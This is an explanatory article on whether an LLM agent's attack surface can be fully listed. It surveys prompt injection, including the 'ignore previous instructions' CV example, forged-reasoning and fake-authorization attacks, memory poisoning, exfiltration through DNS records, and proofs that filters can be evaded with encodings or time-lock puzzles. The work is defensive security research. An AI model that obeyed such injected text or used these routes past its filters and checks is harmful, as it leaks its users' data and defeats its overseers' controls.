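# Can the attack surface of an LLM agent be enumerated completely?

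## What an agent harness is and what can be attacked

An LLM agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. These agents write code, answer mail and browse the web for people, so they read text that strangers wrote and act with their owner's permissions. An adversary can try to steer the agent through that text or extract private data through its actions. The agent's attack surface is the set of interfaces, connections and stored data through which an adversary can send data into the system or receive data from it.

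Security teams list the attack surface so that they can examine it item by item. A coverage claim is a claim that someone has found and examined every item of a specified kind within a specified boundary. A company that sells an agent may want to make such a claim, and an auditor may have to judge it. Both need to know how an agent is built, because most of what an adversary can reach is in the software around the model.

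### The harness and the loop

An agent harness is the software around the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent named Claude Code, writes: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The word also has an older use, for scripts that run a program or a model through a set of tests and record the results. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes the two by when control happens, since a test harness observes from outside while an agent harness acts during the task. His definition sets four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; a tool interface to the outside world; active management of what enters the model's context (all the text the model reads before producing its next output); and at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys.

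*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a harness that leaves reasoning entirely to the model and "does not second-guess model outputs", but still enforces sandboxing, which limits what a command can access. The apparent conflict with Macedo's fourth condition disappears if the control applies to actions and not to reasoning.

One pass through the loop has six steps. Bolin (2026) describes most of them for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

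1. The harness assembles the context. In Codex this starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and the developer's instructions. A description of the sandbox, the user's standing instructions and the current working directory come next, and the user's request comes last.
2. The harness calls the model. The text becomes a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary), and the model produces more tokens, one after another.
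3. The harness parses the output. It contains either a final reply or a request for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and some arguments.
4. The harness checks the request against its permission rules. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.
5. The harness carries out the call: it runs the command, fetches the page or writes the file.
6. The harness appends the result to the context and calls the model again.

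The loop ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call. In Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a request to fix failing tests takes four rounds. The model first produces a call to run the tests, which returns three failures. It then produces calls to read two files, followed by calls to make an edit and rerun the tests, and finally reports that the tests pass. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

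The model performs only the second step, and it can only produce text there. That text affects the world only when the harness acts on it. Even a refused tool call goes through the loop. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and typically tries another approach.

This arrangement makes an attack surface easier to list, because engineers can read the harness's code and find each place where it adds text to the context or carries out a request. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), whose system *AGATE* checks tool calls inside three production harnesses, call the harness the natural enforcement point for the same reason. They add that the harness observes the call the model proposes but may not observe the effects of a process started by that call or a remote service that receives it.

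The Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and tools from external servers have to provide their own safeguards. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted item, so the people who run the harness can't read part of the context. The check in step 4 may be made by a classifier, a program trained to sort inputs, rather than by a fixed rule. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in place of a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start in that mode by default in interactive terminal sessions.

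### Why data can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the agent reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in which a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether a candidate's CV meets the requirements, and includes the CV below the instruction. One candidate has added a hidden line telling the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate gets the interview without any password leaking or program crashing.

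Database engineers faced a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and a careless program passes it to the database to run. They solved it with the parameterised query, which sends the command and the values separately, so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent. The harness joins the instruction and the CV into one sequence of tokens, and, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out, the same layers of the model process all of it, whatever the trust level of each source. David C says more bluntly that inside the model there is only a next token to predict, not data or instructions.

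Developers wrap text in role tags that mark it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. But the tags sit in the same stream as everything else, and a model may weigh other cues more heavily. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reports a test of this on an agent with access to a command line and a local file of secrets. The agent was asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload the file. The plain command succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts on most of the models and in 26% on one. When the researchers added forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own working notes, success rose to between 56 and 70% on every model, even though the text was still labelled as tool output. In a further test, they rephrased such forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument,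 and average success fell from 61% to 10%.

Labels therefore reduce the risk of attack by this route but do not eliminate it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues attacked models from 2025, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, by Anthropic's figures, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports the company's best result to that date on an external benchmark of injections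 hidden in outside content. Progress is less even at OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely fell for injections typed straight into the chat but fell more often for those that came through tools and external content.

These gains make an attack less likely to work, but they don't change the attack surface. A stranger can send a message to an agent's mailbox whether the model follows one hidden instruction in twenty or one in fifty, so the list of places to examine stays the same.

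### Interface, weakness, technique and attack

Suppose the CV with the hidden line reaches the company by mail and an agent reads it. This involves four different things, which writers on agent security often fail to distinguish.

The interface is the part of the harness that puts the text of a message into the context. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, an American organisation that maintains several of the standard security catalogues, has a close equivalent called an "interaction point", the point in the code where input enters from the external environment. An interface is not a defect, and an agent that handles mail needs this one.

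The weakness is that the model fails to separate text it should assess from text it should obey. MITRE uses "weakness" to mean a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and "vulnerability" to mean a flaw in an actual component that someone can exploit.

The technique, which MITRE calls an "attack pattern", is the general method of hiding an instruction in a document that an agent will read. The attack is what this candidate did to this company with this CV. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also separates the presence of an injection from the success of the attack. The CV contains the hidden line even if the model ignores it, and a detector that finds such lines doesn't show whether the model would have obeyed them.

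MITRE keeps weakness types, specific exploitable instances and attack patterns in three separate catalogues. None of these catalogues lists interfaces, because each system has its own, which its engineers have to list.

The research literature uses the term "attack surface" more loosely. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of tool-using agents, summarise it in a table whose first column is headed "Vector/Surface". Its eight rows include "Tool", which is a part of the system, and "Supply chain", which is a way for compromised parts to get in. Their architecture diagram numbers ten attack surfaces. This does little harm in a survey meant to organise attacks, but a team that took eight or ten as the size of its own agent's surface would be counting the wrong thing. A list borrowed from published attacks is also skewed towards what researchers have studied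 most. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection and the hijacking of tool calls still dominate, while the corruption of stored state is only now becoming a central concern.

The four kinds also differ in how many members they have. Engineers can count the interfaces in the code, but there is no limit to the number of wordings. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Interfaces and techniques also don't match one to one, since the hidden-instruction technique works through mail, a web page or a project file, and each of those interfaces allows many other techniques.

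### The office agent

The office agent is an invented example. A small company gives it to an employee to read and send mail, look things up on the web, edit project files, run commands on the employee's computer and use tools on one external server that another firm operates. It also has a memory store, which holds text that the harness saves in one session and gives to the model in a later one. The agent has five channels, nine entry points (places where outside data enters the system) and seven exit points (places where the system sends data out or acts on something outside itself).

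| Channel | Entry points | Exit points |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | user message | reply |
| Mail | mail | sent mail |
| Web | web page | requested web address |
| Local machine | project file; command output; instruction file; retrieved memory entry | written file; shell command; memory write |
| External server | tool description; result | argument to the external server |

The external server accounts for two entry points because its text arrives both before and after the model calls a tool. Before any call, the harness copies the server's description of each tool into the context to show the model what the tool is for. Whoever runs the server writes that description, and a team that inspected only the results of tool calls would miss it. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, developers are supposed to treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from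 a trusted server (quoted in *Tool Metadata Poisoning*). Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, observed that some programs show users the description at the start and do not notify them when it changes.

Command output differs from a project file because a command can print text from almost anywhere, such as an error log or a package it has just downloaded. The instruction file holds standing directions for the project, and the harness loads it in every session, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md. A requested web address is an exit even when the agent is only reading a page, because whoever runs the site receives the address, which can contain data.

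Other people can alter four kinds of stored data: the mailbox, the project files, the instruction file and the memory store. Anyone who knows the mail address can add to the mailbox. Colleagues can change the project files and the instruction file. The memory store holds 200 entries, and the harness retrieves three at a time. An outsider can alter the store indirectly by getting the agent to save something false or harmful (memory poisoning). An entry saved in one session can be retrieved in another, so the store is both a destination and a source of data.

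A person approves two of the seven exits, sent mail and shell commands. The other five run without review: replies, requested web addresses, written files, arguments to the external server and memory writes. In a case Zhang and colleagues describe, a maintenance guide tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a local file and put it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address book. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's secret credential, and whoever controls the domain can read it. The office agent could leak data in a similar way by reading a project file and passing one line of it to the external server as an argument, and neither step would need the employee's approval.

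## Choosing what the claim is to be complete about

A team that has listed the office agent's nine entry points and seven exit points may want to call its work complete. That claim could mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The interface claim is that the list contains every interface within a stated boundary. A critic can refute it by finding one unlisted place inside the boundary where data enters or leaves. For example, if the team had listed the external server's results but not its tool descriptions, a critic could disprove the claim by pointing to a single line of the harness's code.

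The deviation claim is that the team has considered every deviation from intended behaviour in a stated model of the system. Analysts form a deviation by joining a guideword (a standard word such as "no", "more" or "other than") to a property of one part of the system. For example, joining "other than" to the sender of an email gives an email from someone other than the person it names. The guidewords and properties are both finite lists, so their combinations form a finite table, and one empty cell refutes the claim. The claim can still be true when the model is wrong. If the team's diagram wrongly shows the memory store as read-only, the team can fill every cell without considering memory poisoning.

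The attack claim is that the team knows every attack that would succeed. One new successful attack refutes it. This claim would be the most useful to a customer, but to support it the team would have to try every input or find an argument that covers them all.

### Counting the inputs

A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a context of n tokens can receive Vⁿ different full-length texts, because each of the n positions can hold any of the V tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token emails. A computer that had tested a trillion of them a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁰. For a context of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is 10 to the power of 500,000.

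The set is finite, so a search would eventually end, but it would take too long to be practical. People often prove facts about sets too large to search. If a harness cuts every email off after 2,000 tokens, an engineer can confirm by reading the code that the model never receives a longer one. Such a proof needs some structure that lets one argument cover many inputs. Nobody has yet found a structure in a large model's weights that separates all the texts the model will obey from those it won't.

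Testing a sample of known attacks is a poor substitute. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) sent an email assistant messages falsely claiming that its user had already authorised a reply. The assistant ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had instructions to send mail without asking whenever that seemed appropriate. These prepared messages worked in 0.67% of cases. A second model then rewrote the messages after each failure, in three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds each, and the attack succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. Newer models may resist these messages, but a team that had tested only the prepared ones would have thought its assistant was almost immune.

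### Rice's theorem

The office agent can also run programs through its shell command, which creates a different kind of difficulty. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does, not how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

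Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program will ever upload a certain secret file. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w in isolation and then uploads the file. The new program uploads the file if and only if M stops on w, so the checker could decide whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this (the halting problem), so the checker can't exist.

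In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program, only a few lines long, that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still unproved when he wrote in November 2026. He ran the program for up to a million steps without seeing a violation. Watching a program run can confirm that a violation has happened, but not that one never will, however long the run.

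According to Pérez-Acle, this applies to an agent under three conditions. The agent must be able to submit programs in a general-purpose language with no fixed limit on running time, the rule must concern what the programs do, and every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. The office agent meets the first condition unless its harness stops commands after a set time. A chatbot with no tools and a cap on reply length doesn't meet it, because the model does a bounded amount of computation for each token. Strictly speaking, no real computer meets it either, because memory is finite. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concede this about their own use of the theorem in *LLM Censorship*.

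A time limit makes the question decidable, because a checker can run the program in a sandbox until the limit and observe what it does. The check can still be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on at least one program. His proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that answers early is wrong about it. Finite memory doesn't guarantee a fast check either. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, and a checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case.

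Ordinary programs rarely cause this trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all the unsafe ones. This offers security teams only limited reassurance, because attackers don't pick programs at random.

### Why no filter catches everything

A team with a complete list of attacks that software could check could build a perfect filter by blocking everything on the list and passing the rest. Proofs that certain filters can't exist therefore also count against any claim to have listed every attack, to the extent that the proofs' assumptions hold.

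Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that reads a model's output and blocks forbidden content. They assume that the model can encode its output when instructed, and that the user may know how to decode it while the filter does not. They also count an encoded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Any harmless-looking output could then be a forbidden text in code, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. The argument relies on codes that could exist, and for most harmless sentences no real user has a code that turns them into something dangerous. But a simple code is often enough to get past a filter. For example, a filter that searched the office agent's requested web addresses for client names would miss a name with every letter shifted three places.

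The paper also describes an attack that needs no code. A user asks for individually harmless parts of ransomware in separate conversations, then assembles them.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can't detect some harmful prompts. Their attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long computation to open. The locked request looks like a string of random digits, and the attacker uses it in place of random numbers to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the words, opens the puzzle and obeys the request. The filter doesn't have time to open the puzzle, and without opening it the filter can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

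The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary enough to hide the digits, and that the filter is much faster than the model. It also needs a model built to look for hidden digits. The authors concede that such a model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, such as the 2016 attack on Ethereum that took more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason for caution, but their theorem shows only that some model defeats every fast filter, not that the model in the office agent does.

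Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such rewriter can leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and also make every output strictly safe. The proof treats prompts as points in a continuous space, each with a risk score. Some prompts sit exactly on the danger threshold, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. The rewriter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave the borderline prompts unchanged too. Under further assumptions about how steeply risk rises near the threshold, the paper proves that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through.

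Text is made of discrete tokens, so continuity is a strong assumption. The paper also proves a version for finite sets, in which a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This does little harm if the rewriter replaces every attack with the same refusal. The theorems don't cover filters that reject prompts, filters on outputs, or human review, which the office agent has for sent mail and shell commands.

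The argument most relevant to the office agent requires neither cryptography nor continuity. Suppose someone emails the agent to request a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. If the claim is true, the agent should act on the request, and if it is false, the email is an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent that can't check the claim receives the same input in both cases, so it must act with the same probability p in both. It errs with probability p when the email is an attack and 1 − p when the email is honest. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

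This undermines the idea of a list of attacks, because the same text can belong on the list in one situation but not in another. The paper notes that its proof may not apply to every deployment, since such pairs of situations need not exist, and that a trusted check removes the ambiguity, for example if the agent can ask the user or verify the sender's identity cryptographically.

Measurements weakly support the same conclusion. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found that harmful outputs, identified by keywords, fell as filters did more work but levelled off above zero.

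### Listing too much on purpose

None of this rules out the interface claim or the deviation claim, because neither requires separating harmful inputs from harmless ones. A team can use a sound over-approximation, which is a set that contains everything of interest and may also contain other things.

Compilers and operating systems have long worked this way. The Linux kernel accepts small extension programs from users, and its verifier admits only those it can prove safe. It rejects some harmless programs, but it never has to decide the hard cases. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs get through a very crude rule of this kind, which rejects any program that contains the forbidden instruction anywhere, even in a part that never runs. He applied it to every possible machine of a simple type with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe machine, but it admitted 71.9%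 of the safe ones with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

A claim to have enumerated an attack surface completely should be about the harness's source code rather than its behaviour. Whether a given line will ever add outside text to the context is a question about behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. An engineer can usually tell by reading the line whether it could add outside text if it ran. If the team lists every line that could, along with any doubtful ones, the list may include some lines that never run, but it won't miss an interface in the code the team has read.

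The office agent's single entry for mail covers all 10¹⁰⁰ mails of 20 tokens and every longer one. Its single exit for shell commands likewise covers every program the agent could run, including the one that tests Goldbach's conjecture. But both are coarse. The entry for mail doesn't distinguish dangerous mails from harmless ones, so the team has to treat all mail as possibly hostile.

The deviation claim avoids undecidability even more simply, because the analysts build the table and can mark a deviation as possible whenever they can't exclude it. In both cases the guarantee holds only for the system as modeled. If the harness loads a plug-in that the engineers never read, their list can be sound for the code they examined and still miss an interface in the running system.

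### A completeness score of 0.93

Some authors express completeness as a number. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reports a completeness score of 0.93 out of 1.00 for a threat model of LLM systems. Karagjaur identified 24 kinds of threat from 45 sources, so a reader might take the score to mean that the threat model covers 93% of threats, or 93% of the places where an attack can occur.

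The denominator is seven, the number of system assets in Karagjaur's own diagram: the input interface, the model, the hardware, the enabling software, the supporting infrastructure, the processing system and the training system. He looked for each one in the documentation and code of Mistral Small 3.1, an openly available model from the French company Mistral. An asset scored 1 if he found a matching component, 0.5 if the match was partial and 0 if there was none. Six assets scored 1. The training system scored 0.5 because Mistral had published tools for fine-tuning but no description of its training pipeline. The scores add up to 6.5, and dividing by 7 gives about 0.93.

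The score therefore measures how much of the diagram appears in the product, whereas a coverage claim needs to measure how much of the product appears in the diagram. If Mistral's system had ten more components that were missing from Karagjaur's diagram, the score would still be 0.93. A diagram with one box, labelled "model", would have scored 1.00. The boxes also overlap, since Karagjaur defines the processing system as the hardware, the enabling software and the supporting infrastructure. Without the processing system box, the score would be 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.

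Because the training system was only a partial match and received half a point, Karagjaur classed the threats against it as inapplicable to Mistral Small. The list of threats was therefore shorter because the analyst lacked information. But Mistral must have trained the model somehow, and missing documentation would not stop an attacker who could tamper with the training data.

The score also doesn't measure resistance to attack. In the same thesis, 57 of 73 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) produced harmful output, and 51 still did with Mistral's official safeguard switched on. Karagjaur acknowledges that the score may oversimplify and that his own judgement may have biased it.

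The office agent would score 16 out of 16 if its team checked its nine entry points and seven exit points against a list the team wrote itself. The score would mean more if someone else compiled the list from the harness's code, or used repeated searches to estimate how many points everyone had missed.

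## Listing the interfaces of the harness

A team can compile a list of interfaces from the harness's code in five steps:

1. Fix the version of the system and the boundary of the claim.
2. Extract the tools, prompts, memory and permissions from the code and configuration files.
3. Trace how data can move between them.
4. Run the agent to check the list against what happens.
5. Compare the list with published ones.

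Software can do much of steps 2 and 3, and the researchers who built it have measured some of what it misses.

### Fixing the version and the boundary

An agent's interfaces can change while its code stays the same. The office agent's user could connect a second external server, or turn off an approval prompt, by editing a settings file. The harness's version number is therefore not enough to identify the system.

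*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an "agent bill of materials", modelled on the lists of components that software companies publish for their products. It would record the model's version, the version and permissions of each connected tool, and a hash of the system prompt (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does). A hash of the initial memory would be optional. The proposal is not yet a standard, and for closed models it depends on the provider, because customers can't hash weights they don't have.

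The team should record the version of its scanning tool too. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, scanned five code repositories and found 531 sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file. A later version of the scanner found 508 in the same code because Cui had changed its filters. Someone who compared the two inventories without knowing this might think the attack surface had shrunk.

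For the office agent, the team draws the boundary around the harness, its settings, the four kinds of stored data and the text exchanged with the external server. The boundary excludes the server's code, because another firm holds it, as well as the training of the model and the delivery of software updates.

### Building a dependency graph

Ordinary code analysis follows function calls, but many connections in an agent aren't function calls. A developer usually gives an agent a tool by adding the tool's name to a list. The framework, the library the agent is built on, then offers the tool to the model, so no line of the developer's program calls it.

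*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recovers these connections with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser builds a graph with six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities such as tools, memory states, and control policies such as approval rules. Three kinds of edge join them. Binding edges show which parts belong to which agent, control edges show what an agent can call or hand work to, and data edges show where information can travel.

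Their worked example has two agents. A research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email if a person approves. The two share a memory file. The analyser builds the graph as follows:

1. It recognises the framework's constructs, such as the one that creates an agent or declares a tool. It knows 143 of them across five frameworks.
2. It traces each name to its definition. The name `send_email` in the operations agent's tool list leads to a remote tool whose settings always require approval.
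3. It records what it has learned as simple facts, for example that the operations agent can call the email tool and that an approval rule guards the call.
4. It turns the facts into edges. One control path runs from the operations agent through the approval rule to the email tool. A data path runs from the research agent through the shared memory file to the operations agent.

The analyser can't predict whether the model will search the web or send an email, so it includes every action the program permits. An interface claim requires this kind of over-approximation.

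Once the graph exists, the team can query it. Wang and colleagues looked for cases where text from a prompt can reach an agent that can call a sensitive tool and supplies that tool's arguments. They ran this query on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, and it flagged 238 of them.

A cautious graph of the office agent connects each of its nine entry points to each of its seven exit points, because anything the harness puts into the context can influence anything the model requests. This gives 63 pairs. A person approves outgoing mail and shell commands, so 18 of those pairs pass through an approval rule and 45 do not. The graph also has a loop, because what the agent writes to memory can return to the context as a retrieved memory entry.

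Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, finds each sensitive operation and traces its inputs back through the code to see whether the agent can influence them. To show why this tracing is useful, Cui compares three tools that all run a command on the computer. One runs whatever text the agent supplies, one replaces that text with a fixed command, and one checks the text against a list of allowed commands. A scanner that only searched for the command-running function would treat all three alike.

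Across 67 repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 sensitive operations and traced a source for 9,821 of them, or 41.15%. The share was 84.14% for operations that write files, but only 11.28% for calls to external tools and 1.87% for browser control. A team can't remove the other 14,045 operations from its list, because data may reach them by routes the analyser can't follow.

Cui also reports that the analyser built a graph for 100% of the operations. Cui explains that this means the analyser produced one graph per operation, not that the graphs are correct or complete. Like Karagjaur's 0.93, the figure does not measure coverage.

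A sensitive operation is not necessarily a vulnerability either. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours under controlled conditions and confirmed one vulnerability, with another case awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't qualify because of safeguards or the conditions of use. Cui selected the 22 cases for closer study, so they don't show what share of all 23,866 operations is dangerous.

### What the tools found and missed

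Inventory tools can produce very different results for the same code. On 60 sampled projects, AgentFlow recovered 314 capabilities and 39 memory states. Of two earlier tools, Agent-Wiz recovered 35 capabilities and Agentic Radar recovered 54, and neither recovered any memory states. Agentic Radar also failed to run on 29 of the projects. A team that relied on either earlier tool could have missed the office agent's memory store.

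A long inventory can still miss whole categories of component. Wang and colleagues also compared tools that produce bills of materials on 100 projects. Trusera's scanner listed the most items, 3,615, but none of them was an agent, a tool, a prompt or a memory state. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items, including 784 agents and 565 capabilities, and recorded 1,008 links between components.

These counts don't show how much AgentFlow missed, since that would require knowing the true totals. Researchers have measured recall, the share of real items that a tool finds, mainly for vulnerabilities. Vulnerability recall is weaker evidence about an interface list, because an interface may have several vulnerabilities or none.

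Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, tested their scanner on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 of them, a recall of 95%, and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10. Part of the difference came from 10 vulnerabilities in configuration files for external servers, which Agent Audit reads as structured settings and Semgrep does not.

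Agent Audit mainly targets Python, and both of its misses were in a sample written in TypeScript and Markdown. One was a credential in a Markdown file, and the other involved a background program, for which the tool did not yet have a rule. The tool also traces data only within a single function, so it can lose track of a value passed between functions.

The same people wrote Agent Audit's rules and built this benchmark, and the tool did worse when others tested it. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Agent Audit with the paper's own system, AgentLens, on Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and Aider, a coding agent. Agent Audit found no confirmed vulnerabilities in Langflow and three in Aider, while AgentLens found 11 in Langflow and eight in Aider. Some of Agent Audit's reports concerned dummy keys in test files, which were harmless when the program ran.

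Lv and colleagues had a stake in this result, and they counted only problems they could confirm, so a static scanner might point to a real interface and still score nothing. But the comparison shows that a recall of 95% on one benchmark can't be assumed to hold for another system.

AgentLens combines static analysis with execution. It builds a graph, marks suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards on it, and finds paths from entry points to sensitive operations. It then runs the agent to see which paths lead to a security violation. It tested 70 paths across five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Twelve of these now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

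The number of suspected weaknesses was a poor guide to the number confirmed. AgentLens marked 303 components as suspect in the agent Goose and confirmed 12 vulnerabilities. In Roo-Code, it marked only 31 and confirmed 10.

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those five agents contain, so Lv and colleagues also tested AgentLens on 20 published vulnerabilities in one version of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They chose cases that they could reproduce on Linux and that had different root causes. AgentLens found 15 of the 20, a recall of 75%, with no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that AgentLens uses, found none, two and two in three attempts without the rest of the system.

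The graph and the testing procedure therefore added a great deal, at least with that model. Newer models may do better unaided. The 75% may also be too high for unknown vulnerabilities, because someone had already found all 20 of these, and the model's training data could have included descriptions of some of the published ones.

Wang and colleagues manually checked 100 risks that AgentFlow reported and found that 73 were real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the data path existed but led to a tool that was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it, such as a calculator or a read-only database query. These 25 would still be correct entries in a list of interfaces.

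A later check of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. That is a rate per hundred agents without a report, not per hundred risks, so if such agents greatly outnumber those with a report, AgentFlow could miss more risks than it finds.

### What the source code doesn't show

Some agents' tools aren't fixed until the program runs, because it selects them from a database at start-up or queries an external server for a list. Wang and colleagues list such dynamic binding among the causes of AgentFlow's misses, and Cui warns that dynamic registration can leave AgentSecGraph's evidence incomplete. Agent Audit partly addresses this with a command that connects to a running server and reads its tools' descriptions without calling the tools. For the office agent, this would capture the descriptions as they were at the time of the scan, but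 not later changes.

An agent can also write new code. In one test by Lv and colleagues, Aider wrote and saved a function that fetched any web address it received without checking the destination. This gave the project a way to send data out that no earlier scan could have listed. The office agent could do the same, but its list would still cover the new code because it includes all shell commands as a single exit. If the team had instead listed each existing script as a separate exit, the list would be out of date as soon as the agent wrote another.

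When the agent calls a remote service, the code shows only the call, not whether the service stores the data, forwards it or passes it to another model. So the team can list the office agent's connection to the external server, but nothing beyond it.

Permissions often depend on how someone installed the program. The same line of code may be able to delete one folder on one computer and everything on another. AgentSecGraph recovered no explicit privilege information for any of the 23,866 operations.

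Finally, many agents are hard to analyse because of the language or framework they use, or because their code is secret. AgentFlow handles only Python programs built on five frameworks and excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. Outsiders analysing a closed-source product have to rely mostly on documentation.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that leaves unknown in a survey of 40 coding harnesses, 27 open source and 13 closed. It checked each harness for ten security mechanisms, including network isolation, limits on file paths, lists of allowed commands, audit logs and filters for prompt injection. Three language models and two researchers independently rated each of the 400 combinations of harness and mechanism. A rating stood if at least three of the five agreed, and the researchers settled the 18 cases without a majority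 after consulting a colleague.

They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cells of the table and absent in 83. The other 112 were unresolved because the evidence was missing or contradictory. The unresolved share was 15.9% for open-source harnesses and 53.1% for closed ones. For prompt-injection filters, they couldn't resolve any of the 13 closed products.

Any summary depends heavily on how unresolved cells are counted. Mechanisms were present in 51% of all cells, but in 71% of the cells the researchers could resolve. If every unresolved mechanism turned out to exist, the share of all cells would be 79%. An interface list also needs an "unknown" category, because a team that records "unknown" as "absent" will claim more than it has established.

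The 400 cells cover security mechanisms, not interfaces, and having more mechanisms is not always better. One of the ten, automatic approval, removes a check, and Zhu and colleagues found that it made attacks much more successful. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off until the user turns them on, so two companies can run the same version of a harness with different protections. This is another reason to record the settings along with the code.

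### Checking the list by running the agent

The team can test its list by placing a different harmless marker, such as a random word, in each place where outside data might enter. It then runs ordinary tasks and searches the assembled context for the markers. For the office agent, it might put one marker in the body of an email, another in the sender's name and another in the name of an attachment. If a marker reaches the context by a route that isn't on the list, the team adds that route. It can check exits by recording network connections, file changes and new processes while the agent works.

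A test run can add items to the list, but failing to reach an item is weak evidence for removing it. When Lv and colleagues tried AgentFuzz, an earlier testing tool, on Aider, it identified 171 chains of function calls leading to 44 sensitive operations. None of its 30 test messages reached any of those operations, yet AgentLens confirmed eight vulnerabilities in the same program. Even with the same graph, five runs of AgentLens on Aider varied between seven and eight vulnerabilities, with an average of 7.2.

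Running the agent can also show that a safeguard checks the wrong thing. One vulnerability in Aider began with a project file that presented the address of an internal cloud service as documentation. One function extracted the address and asked the user to confirm the request, and another fetched the address. Neither checked whether it pointed inside the company's network. A list that recorded only "user confirms web requests" would have made this path look safe.

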